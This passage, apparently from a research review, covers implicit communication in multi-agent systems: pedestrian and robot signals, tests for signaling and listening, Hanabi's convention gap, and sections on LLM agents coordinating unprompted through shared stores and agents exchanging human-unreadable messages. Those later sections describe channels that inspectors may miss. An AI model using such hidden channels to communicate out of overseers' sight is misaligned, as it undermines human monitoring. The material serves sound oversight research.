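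People reported feeling safest when the car braked gently and used the light. Their crossing decisions also indicated that the light was effective with gentle braking. These results favor using a light to confirm a movement people can already see, rather than to make up for late braking. But the light may have been less effective with late braking only because it turned green later, when the car was closer.

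Virtual reality makes such experiments safer, but it can change the results. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compared how 18 people responded to the same braking and light signals at a real crosswalk and at a virtual copy of it. People were more cautious in virtual reality, and the interface significantly influenced their behavior there. A display that changes behavior in virtual reality therefore still needs to be tested on a real road.

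Pedestrians may also act on different cues from the ones they say they use. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that people still rely on a vehicle's movement when deciding to cross, even though they say they prefer vehicles with external interfaces. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, 24 participants reported relying mainly on explicit signals, nearly all of them visual, and only three on the vehicle's movement alone. Although these are self-reports, they are a good reason not to make speech the only explicit signal.

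### Which signal suits which situation

None of the experiments covered here compared a well-planned legible path with text and speech in person, so the ranking from the video study does not establish which is best in general. The choice depends more on what the partner needs to know and when.

Explicit signals are best for a decision that movement would reveal too late, such as who goes first. A practical rule from Che and colleagues' planner is to signal only when the partner is undecided and a wrong guess would matter. Speech can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, and text works in a noisy place, but both require a shared language. In a crowd, people may not know whom a message is for. A vibration reaches only the intended person, but that person has to wear a device and learn its code.

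Lights work well for a state that already has a familiar color, such as red for a fault. A designer who wants a light to mean something new, such as a turn, should plan to teach people what it means. When a person is giving a robot instructions, the robot's gaze and other immediate reactions can show whether it has understood them, before a mistake affects later steps.

Movement is better for information that keeps changing, such as which side the robot will pass on or whether it is still slowing down. It can also help people who are too busy to read a display. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway study, distracted walkers and the robot were on a safe course 2.35 seconds before their closest approach when the robot signaled the side on which they were already starting to pass, compared with 0.81 seconds when it gave no signal. Some of this difference came from the robot's own swerving.

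A robot that uses both movement and explicit signals should make them agree in timing as well as meaning. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) warns that a mismatch between a vehicle's signal and its behavior can confuse pedestrians and interfere with how they read its movement. If a car shows green before it starts to brake, a pedestrian has to decide whether to trust the light or the car's speed. Che and colleagues' model predicts that people will trust the explicit signal at first and gradually shift to trusting the movement, but by then a pedestrian may already have stepped into the road.

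## Measuring whether behavior informs a partner's decisions

Two agents can coordinate well without either learning anything from the other's behavior, because both may know the task or react to the same events. To show that one agent's actions inform its partner's decisions, a tester needs evidence that the actions depend on something the partner cannot observe, and that the partner would have chosen differently after seeing different actions.

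The team's score can mislead a tester about whether Ann's actions inform Ben's decisions. The tester could hide Ann's actions from Ben and see whether the score falls, but Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on any unfamiliar input, even if the missing information was never useful to it. They recommend training one set of agents with the signal and another without it, and they treat a higher score with the signal as sufficient evidence of communication. However, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) note in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that adding a channel also adds network capacity, which can help agents learn even if they never communicate through the channel.

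### Testing whether actions depend on private information

To test for positive signaling, researchers keep everything Ben can observe the same, vary Ann's private information, and record what she does. In Hanabi, for example, a program can take a saved position, replace Ben's newest card, a playable green 1, with an unplayable green 4, and run Ann's policy again. A "red" hint would point to the same cards in both positions, so if Ann gives it only when Ben has the green 1, her choice conveys something beyond the hint's literal content.

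When only game records are available, the tester can estimate the mutual information between Ann's private information and her action. The estimate must account for what Ben already knows. If Ann hints "red" mostly early in the game, when more of the remaining cards are playable, her hints will correlate with whether his newest card is playable, but he will learn nothing from them that he couldn't infer from the stage of the game. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) defines a stricter test for such cases, in which a message signals a piece of information only if it still depends on that information after controlling for everything else the sender has seen and done.

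Small samples also make unrelated quantities look slightly related. The tester can shuffle the actions between comparable positions, repeat the calculation, and count only the mutual information above the shuffled value.

### Signals that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues showed that positive signaling can occur without positive listening. They trained pairs of agents with partly aligned interests on one-round games. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. The agents exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously.

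The researchers measured speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It was well above the level for random messages, and one agent appeared to be announcing its moves. They then changed the training in three ways:

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random message replaces each message before the partner sees it | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
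| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Messages were about as consistent with the sender's actions when no partner received them, so their usefulness to a partner cannot explain the consistency. The messages and actions came from the same hidden layers. Training had organized those layers around choosing actions, so even an untrained message output reflected the choice. Most of the consistency disappeared when separate networks produced the messages and actions.

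Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. A network could predict the partner's action from the payoffs about as well without the message as with it.

Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, and agents with fully shared rewards would have more reason to listen. But the result is a strong warning for anyone studying ordinary actions, because almost all such actions meet the definition of positive signaling.

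Testers can also miss communication if they examine the wrong part of the behavior. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of the content of their messages. A pause by a robot or a person could also convey information, so a test should record timing as well as the choice of action.

### Testing whether the partner responds

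A test of positive listening changes the action that the partner observes. With simulated agents, it can work as follows:

1. Save a position from a real game, including the contents of Ben's memory.
2. Record the probability of each action he might take next.
3. Replace Ann's action, in his input only, with another that she could plausibly have taken.
4. Record his probabilities again, and repeat the comparison over many positions.

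Changing only Ben's input separates his response to what he sees from the physical effects of Ann's action, such as pushing him or blocking his way. In Hanabi, the tester also has to account for what a hint literally says about the cards. Suppose the red and blue stacks are at the same height and, for each rank, as many red cards as blue cards are visible. If "red" and "blue" would each point only to Ben's second card, both hints have the same literal implications for whether his newest card is playable. If he plays his newest card after "red" but not after "blue", he is using more than the hint's literal content.

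The measured effect of a message depends on what replaces it in the comparison. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents in which one passed its internal numerical state to the other instead of text. On a set of school math problems, the message lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by only 1.0 percentage point compared with no message. The difference was small because a message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and switching to the message about the right problem raised it by 5.2. On a harder set, messages raised accuracy by 15.0 points compared with no message, but messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.3.

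Deleting a signal mixes the effect of its content with the effect of receiving any signal. To isolate the content, a tester can replace the sender's action with one the sender took in a similar position when its private information was different. Zhang and Emu also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. This shows whether the receiver needed the sender's message or only more computation.

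To measure how finely a receiver distinguishes signals, Cope and Schoots count the alternative signals that would have changed its choice. Suppose Ben plays his newest card after "red" or "yellow" and discards after any of the other eight hints. If Ann says "red", eight of the nine alternatives would have changed what he did.

A positive result shows that a signal affects behavior in the positions tested. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which uses shuffled messages in this way, cautions that the method can show a local effect in the game but does not establish that a learned symbol has a meaning people could interpret.

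### How a common cause imitates communication

Researchers often have only records of what two agents did. From these, they can calculate the mutual information between one agent's action and the other's next action, a measure called instantaneous coordination. This measure can be high even if neither agent responds to the other.

Suppose a target appears on the left or right with equal probability. Ann and Ben both see it, and each independently goes to the correct side 90% of the time. Ann moves first, but Ben ignores her. They both go left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. The full table is:

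| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes left | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Ann goes right | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The mutual information of 0.32 bits comes entirely from the target and is not far below the highest value that Grupen and colleagues measured for their pursuers.

Now consider a team in which Ben cannot see the target and copies Ann's move 82% of the time. This team produces exactly the same table. No amount of data on the two agents' moves could tell the teams apart, but an experiment that sets Ann's move by coin flip can:

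| Chance that Ben goes left | Both follow the target | Ben follows Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses to go left | 82% | 82% |
| Ann chooses to go right | 18% | 18% |
| The experimenter sends Ann left | 50% | 82% |
| The experimenter sends Ann right | 50% | 18% |

If the records included the target's position, the tester could also compare only rounds in which the target was on the same side. In the first team, Ann's move would then not help predict Ben's. This works only for causes that were recorded. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) discusses agents' hidden intentions, a cause that records usually omit. Its remedy is to mix random actions into each agent's policy, so that different actions occur in the same situation. Testers can do the same with a finished team, but Ann's signals stay reliable only if random actions are rare.

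Mutual information can also miss real communication. Suppose Ben must go to Ann's side in half of the rounds and to the opposite side in the rest, and he always knows which kind of round it is. He watches her and gets every round right. Over all rounds, he goes left equally often whichever way she goes, so the mutual information between their moves is zero, even though it is one bit within each kind of round. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example and therefore calculate the effect of a message separately in each game before averaging.

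### Causal influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the causal influence of Ann's action *a* on Ben's action *b* as

D( p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s) )

Here *s* includes what Ben observes and his memory, and the sum covers every action a′ Ann might have taken. The first distribution describes what he does after her actual action. The second averages over her possible actions, so it describes what he would do if he ignored her choice. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

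In the team where Ben follows Ann, he goes left 82% of the time after she does, compared with 50% on average, so her influence is 0.32 bits. In the team where both follow the target, changing her move does not change his probabilities, so her influence is zero. When the tester holds the right variables fixed, the average influence equals the mutual information between the two actions in that situation. If the tester does not hold Ben's memory fixed, an earlier event that affected both agents could be a common cause of their actions.

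Jaques and colleagues used this measure as a training reward in games where agents gathered apples. One agent rewarded for influence learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so when it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple it couldn't see itself. The researchers found this behavior by examining high-scoring agents, so the example shows what the reward can produce but not how often it does.

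In a separate experiment with a message channel, an agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Averaging over a whole game can therefore make a rare but important signal look negligible, so testers should also examine the moments of highest influence individually.

If the tester cannot query Ben's policy, a network trained to predict his actions can replace it, but its errors make the estimates less reliable. The basic measure also covers only his next action. In the Hanabi finesse, Cathy plays her card two turns after the hint, so a test has to follow the game for longer to detect the full effect.

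An action can strongly influence a partner without helping or even informing them. For example, Ann can change Ben's route by standing in a narrow corridor. A tester can check whether Ben benefits from observing Ann's action by comparing the team's reward when his input contains her real action with the reward when it contains a replacement.

### How the convention gap works

Hanabi allows a test that uses only game records. Fukushima and colleagues, who introduced the convention gap in September 2026, compare how often plays fail with how often they should fail if players had only the literal content of hints and the cards in view. For *N* plays, the gap is

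(1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the literal probability that play *i* fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 if it doesn't. A positive gap means that plays fail less often than predicted.

To calculate p̂, a program considers every hand *x* that the player could hold, given all the hints received and the cards in view. It weights each hand by W(x), the number of ways the unseen cards could produce it:

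p̂ = Σ 1[the chosen card is unplayable in x] W(x) / Σ W(x)

In the earlier example of the red or blue card, only the red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable among the eight unseen copies. The other five are not, so p̂ is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays in positions like this and only 20 failed, the gap would be 42.5 percentage points.

If hints had also identified another card in the hand as the last unseen red 2, the chosen card could be one of only seven remaining copies. Two of those would be playable, and p̂ would rise to 5/7. An approximation that ignores how identifying one card changes the probabilities for another would have overstated the gap in human pairs by 2.0 points.

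Fukushima and colleagues prove that the expected gap is zero under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the response that the rules produce, meaning which cards a hint points to or which card a play or discard reveals.
- The receiver, whose plays are being scored, acts only on the game record and the partner's visible cards.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a fair shuffle, all the deals that fit what the receiver has seen start out equally likely. Each would have produced the same responses to the partner's choices, so under the second condition the partner was equally likely to make those choices in every one of these deals. Under the third condition, the same is true of the receiver's own choices. Multiplying equal starting probabilities by equal likelihoods leaves the deals equally likely, so the true chance of failure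 is p̂, the share of these deals in which the card is unplayable.

A receiver cannot create a gap by choosing cards cleverly, since p̂ already accounts for everything in the record. This holds on average over many games, but a single game can differ by chance.

Fukushima and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated players that met all three conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points over about 2.06 million plays. If the shuffle is fair and the receiver has no outside information, a gap that persists over many games must therefore come from the partner's choices.

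### Results for people and AI agents

The first three rows of this table compare the main settings. The next three split people's plays with AI partners by partner, and the rest show off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves.

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
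| Rule-based AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

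The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. Leaving out unfinished games could have biased the result, but those games had a similar gap of 28.5 points.

On the same turns, the safest card by the literal count would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card people in these pairs played, so they were not simply choosing by that count. The gap alone does not provide this evidence about the receiver's side.

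The games with AI partners came from Eger and colleagues' study. Two participants made 53% of the plays, but giving every participant equal weight reduced the gap only to 14.6 points. Each game had a randomly chosen AI partner, which makes the comparison between partners more convincing. All 22 people who played at least three games with Full and three with Outer had a larger gap with Full. The order of Full and Intentional depended on the weighting.

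Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across a person's whole hand than hints from Full or Intentional did. But when people responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with each of the other two. Full and Intentional chose hints to prompt a particular action, and a larger share of the cards they pointed to were playable.

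The near-zero gap for rule-based pairs is little evidence about AI in general, because in 82% of their plays the card was certain to be playable, so p̂ was zero and the play could not contribute to a gap. Among off-belief agents, the gap rose with each level because higher levels took more risks by the literal count without failing more often. The small gap at level 1 is consistent with the theorem, since even an agent trained to read hints literally may choose its own hints according to which cards are playable, which violates the second condition.

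### What a gap cannot show

The convention gap does not measure how much information a partner conveys. It covers only plays, so a convention about which card to discard may hardly affect it. It also depends on how risky the chosen cards were to begin with. A hint that makes a play certain to succeed contributes 10 points if the literal chance of failure was 10%, and 90 points if it was 90%.

A gap also does not show that the players share a convention. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a receiver that always played the newest of the cards a hint had just pointed to. With a partner that hinted playable cards, the gap was 15.5 points, although neither agent had an arbitrary code. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, a gap is evidence of positive signaling, not positive listening. In records of human games, outside information such as chat could also contribute to the gap.

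A larger gap does not mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never failed. Fukushima and Puphal report that level-5 off-belief agents averaged 24.16 points per game, while the human pairs, who had the larger gap, averaged 18.52.

Measuring how many points a convention adds requires a separate experiment. Fukushima and Puphal prevented agents from making a particular kind of play and measured how much their score fell. They compared this with the loss from blocking equally frequent plays at random, since blocking any common move disrupts a game.

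### Why a zero gap does not prove silence

A receiver that plays only cards certain to succeed will always have a gap of zero, however much its partner's choices convey. For example, human partners of the agents Intentional and Outer often hinted playable cards, but both agents waited until the literal content of the hints made a card certain to succeed.

Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 partner, the gap on its plays was only 0.1 points overall:

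| Hints that had pointed to the card | Share of plays | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | −19.5 |
| One | 31% | +2.5 |
| Two or more | 65% | +0.3 |

Cards that no hint had pointed to failed much more often than the literal count predicted. That the partner had not mentioned them probably meant they were unplayable, but the level-1 agent did not recognize this. An analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that the partner's choices conveyed nothing beyond their literal content.

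### Choosing a measure

Tests for signaling and listening need to concern the same information. Ann's "red" hints might depend on whether Ben's newest card is playable, while Ben responds to them by discarding his oldest card. Both tests would be positive, even though Ben isn't using what the hints reveal about his newest card. A tester should specify the private information in advance, then check whether it affects the action and whether the action affects a decision for which that information matters.

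The best measure depends on what the tester can observe or change:

| Available evidence | Measure | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Records of both agents' actions | Mutual information between one agent's action and the other's next action | A relationship, which may come from a common cause |
| Records that also include private information | Mutual information between private information and action, given what the partner knew | Positive signaling |
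| Records of a game in which literal content can be calculated exactly | The convention gap, both overall and for different kinds of play | Choices that conveyed more than their literal content |
| Access to the partner's policy | Causal influence, with the partner's observations and memory unchanged | Positive listening |
| New trials, but no access to the policy | The partner's choices after randomly assigned actions | An effect on the partner, which may be partly physical |
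| New trials with people | Their choices when they can and cannot see the partner's movement | Whether seeing the movement changes what they do |
| Enough computation to retrain the team | The score of teams trained with and without a view of each other's actions | Whether seeing those actions helps the team |

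## Why signals in actions are hard to inspect

A tester can show that one agent's actions inform another without learning what those actions convey. Someone who has to approve a team of agents, or work out why it failed, also needs to know which actions carried information and what it was. This is harder to establish for actions than for messages.

A message channel leaves a list of everything the agents sent, but a record of their actions doesn't show which ones were signals. A Hanabi log shows that Ann hinted "red" and which cards she pointed to, but not that the hint also meant "play your newest card". An inspector could look up such meanings for members of the H-Group, who publish their conventions, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of the conventions it uses.

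### Actions not taken

An action's meaning also depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a delivery robot takes the longer of two corridors. If it always takes the short one when that is clear, another robot can infer that the short corridor is blocked. If it alternates between them to spread the wear on the floor, the other robot can't infer this. The record of the trip is the same in both cases, so an inspector has to find out what the robot does when the short corridor is clear.

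Fukushima and Puphal found a similar case in Hanabi among off-belief agents, which use more conventions at higher levels. When a level-5 agent played a card right after a copy of itself named the card's color, the play failed 0.8% of the time. The failure rate was 13.3% when the hint came from a level-1 agent, apparently because level-1 agents do not reserve color hints for playable cards. A log would show the same kind of hint in both cases.

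Agents can also inform one another by doing nothing. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) analyzed this for computer networks in which messages arrive within a known time. If a machine is set to report every fault, its silence shows that there is no fault, unless the machine itself may have crashed and been unable to report one.

*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) points out that the meaning of silence depends on the sender's rule. A sender can stay silent for 1 and send a message for 0, or do the reverse. Efficient teams have a reason to use silence because it can greatly reduce communication costs. In one of the paper's example networks, it cuts the cost of informing a distant machine from 1,001 to 2 when nothing fails.

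A Hanabi log doesn't record the hints a player chose not to give. Fukushima and colleagues found that when people with AI partners played a card that no hint had pointed to, the play failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the 72.2% predicted from the literal content of the hints. This is likely because the AI partners tended not to hint at unplayable cards, and people did not take the lack of a hint as a warning.

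### Actions with two jobs

An inspector who removes an informative action also changes the task. If Ann is not allowed to hint "red", Ben loses both the hint's conventional meaning and its literal content, and the team keeps a token it would have spent.

With simulated agents, researchers can sometimes hide the action's effects from the receiver instead. Chauhan and Bera did this by keeping one of their two robot arms from sensing the bar that both were holding. Even this may not isolate the signal, because an arm that cannot sense the bar may also be worse at carrying it.

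A sender can encode messages in its choice among equally good actions without lowering its average reward, so the team's score may not reveal a signal.

### Sorting plays to find conventions

In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal published a study of Hanabi that can serve as an inspection procedure. It uses the convention gap, which is the failure rate predicted from literal content minus the observed failure rate, and does not require the inspector to know the code in advance:

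1. Sort every play by its situation, such as what the partner has just done, which hints have pointed to the card, and how long ago. Use half of the games to define the categories and the other half to measure them, so that no pattern is tested on the games that suggested it.
2. Find the categories in which plays fail much less often than their literal content predicts.
3. Block one of these categories. Whenever an agent would make such a play, have it take its next-best action instead. Compare the scores with those from the same decks without the block.
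4. Block plays at random at the same rate. This measures how much of the loss comes simply from interfering with the agent's choices.

For level-5 agents, three-quarters of the gap came from plays where the agent's partner had just named the card's color. The literal chance of failure for these plays averaged 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. Roughly speaking, these agents use a color hint to mean "play this card".

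The result depends on how finely the inspector sorts the plays. Fukushima and Puphal also used a coarse scheme with only five situations. For one of these, cards hinted on an earlier turn, the gap was only 6.4 percentage points at level 5. Finer categories showed that this group included the largest gaps, about 62 points, for cards that the agents knew only by color and played after a delay. The coarse scheme had averaged these with plays that had little or no gap.

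Sorting also revealed a convention that people use and the agents mostly do not. In 193 plays, a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, immediately after a color hint about a different card. The literal chance of failure was 69.6%, so about 134 of these plays should have failed, but only 11 (5.7%) did. This matches the finesse, in which a hint about one card prompts someone to play another. Level-5 agents seldom made such plays, and theirs failed only slightly less often than the literal prediction.

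### What happens when a convention is blocked

Finding a convention does not show how much the team depends on it. Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from playing a card right after a color hint pointed to it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the hints kept much of their meaning. The agents often played the card a turn later. The share of plays using cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points.

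When the researchers stopped the agents from playing cards they knew only by color, the score fell by 5.77 points. Both losses are partly due to the disruption from blocking so many plays.

Random blocking shows how large this disruption can be. The category that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference could be due to chance, so an inspector might conclude from this test alone that the convention hardly matters.

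Fukushima and Puphal blocked the eight categories that contributed most to the gap, both one at a time and all together. The separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. In their view, agents can still use the same information in other ways when only one category is blocked, whereas the joint block closes off several of these ways at once.

The joint block may also have caused a larger loss simply because it interfered with more plays. The researchers estimate that random blocking at the same rate would have caused a loss of about 1.03 points, which leaves 0.81 points unexplained. This estimate is rough because none of the random blocks they ran were as frequent. The eight separate blocks caused no more loss in total than random blocking did. With all eight categories blocked, the gap was still 14.3 points, down from 21.3.

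To find out whether a team can do without a convention, an inspector has to look for substitutes and block them too. The size of a category's gap is a poor guide to how much the score will drop when that category is blocked. Blocking one of the eight categories seemed to improve the score, but the improvement disappeared in a test on fresh decks. With eight categories, one is likely to look unusual by chance.

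The blocking results apply only to trained agents that could not adapt, and a team that retrained after a block might lose less. Fukushima and Puphal could not measure the value of the finesse this way because none of the agents used it often enough. The procedure has the same limits as the convention gap, so it can miss a convention about discarding, for example. It also works only when the inspector can calculate literal content exactly, which few tasks outside Hanabi allow.

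### Agents that did not know they shared a store

Software agents can leave traces for one another in shared files, caches and databases. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would use such a store without being told that anyone else could see it.

Each run gave four agents short arithmetic tasks. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it could save intermediate results, and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, one of these two had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number called C_A, which it had no way to calculate. Its partner could work out that C_A was 39 but needed the 34.

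At each step, an agent could list the names of the entries in the store, read an entry, save one, or submit its answer. In this run, all four agents first found the store empty, then each saved its own result. The two partners listed the entries again, read each other's numbers, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

The researchers built the experiment twice, with the second version programmed independently from a written description. In November 2026, they used both versions to compare shared stores with private ones. They also removed the part of a sentence in the instructions that told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the number of runs out of 50 in each version.

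| Store and instructions | A partner saved its result | An agent read another's entry | Both partners were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, told to check again | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared, not told to check again | 28 and 23 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private, told to check again | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Private, not told to check again | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

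The private stores worked the same way and came with the same instructions, so the comparison is strong evidence that the partners succeeded by using each other's entries. The instruction to check again mattered because the partners first looked at the store before anyone had saved anything. With the instruction, 99 of 100 partners in one version and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after the missing number had appeared. Without it, none did, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely to save its result.

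An inspector reading only the instructions would probably not have guessed that this sentence switched communication on and off. Reading the agents' reasoning would not have helped much either. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the reasoning of 381 agents, across several models, that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned any other party, and 20 of those mentions came before the agent had seen anyone else's entry.

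The agents also saved their results about as often in private stores as in shared ones, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. Behavioral implicit communication requires an action to have the purpose or function of informing, so the agents may not have been communicating by that standard, even though their notes changed what their partners did.

A model may show no sign of communicating only because it has nothing to read. In 100 runs of the original version, none of the partners using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saved an intermediate result. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, both partners found them and answered correctly in all 100 runs. Relying on a model's habits to keep agents separate would therefore be unsafe. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own store unless sharing is intended, and recording who wrote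 each entry.

The experiment made communication fairly easy. The task descriptions gave both partners the names of the missing numbers, so they usually saved the numbers and looked for them under the same names. All four agents in a run were also copies of one model.

### Why counting reads overstates communication

If a log records who wrote each entry, an inspector can count how often one agent reads an entry that another wrote, but the count will include accidental cases. In the run described above, the two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name, "eighth_term". One saved 52, and the other then replaced it with 77. When the first agent read the entry back, which counts as reading another agent's entry, it decided that 77 was incorrect and submitted 52.

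Such accidents can make up most of the count. When the second version of the experiment used its own wording for the tasks, agents using the small model GPT-5 nano read one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs, yet no pair succeeded. The agents had never listed the entries in the store, and many had chosen generic names such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of the 76 reads, an agent was returning to an entry name it had used itself, after another agent had overwritten the value. Only two of the 17 runs included an agent reading an entry it had not also written.

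Leaving out these cases makes the count more useful, but a read still doesn't show that the agent used what it found. Lowe and colleagues recommend intervening on messages for the same reason, and the private stores were an equivalent intervention here. An inspector can also change the partner's number and check whether the final answer changes to match.

### Whether learned messages are any easier to inspect

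Even when agents have a message channel, people may not be able to understand what they send. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret the messages agents invent. Decoding one team's messages may also not help decode another's. In Chauhan and Bera's task with a drone and a ground vehicle, agents using learned two-bit codes succeeded 98% of the time with their own teammates but only 14% of the time with partners from different training runs. The best translation between codes that the researchers could construct recovered at most a quarter of the difference.

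Even opaque messages are easier to test than actions. An inspector can log, remove or replace a message without changing what the sender does in the task. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, did this with messages people cannot read, each made up of four lists of 128 numbers. The agents were diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Two agents each saw one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and the researchers scored one agent's answer.

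The agent answered correctly 72.6% of the time without messages and 80.8% with them. When the researchers substituted messages about a different question, accuracy fell to 46.8%. The agent's own question and fact stayed the same, so the content of the messages must have affected its answers.

In another task, the researchers learned something about what the numbers conveyed without translating them. One agent knew which of ten codes to report, and its partner had the list of codes. When the researchers changed the relevant code on the partner's list, the first agent reported the new code every time. This shows that the messages carried the code, but not how the numbers represented it, so a full account of what a learned message means may still require decoding.

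Zhang and Emu found that even a message about the wrong problem can change the receiver's accuracy, so an inspector should try replacing messages as well as removing them.

The same test is clean for a Hanabi hint only in positions where the original hint and its replacement have the same literal implications for the decision being tested. Changing the path of a robot's reach can also change when the object arrives and whether the partner has to move out of the way.

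Agents that have a message channel can still signal through their actions, so someone who inspects only the messages could miss some of the information they exchange. A test that removes or replaces messages should therefore also check whether the partner still responds to information it should no longer have.
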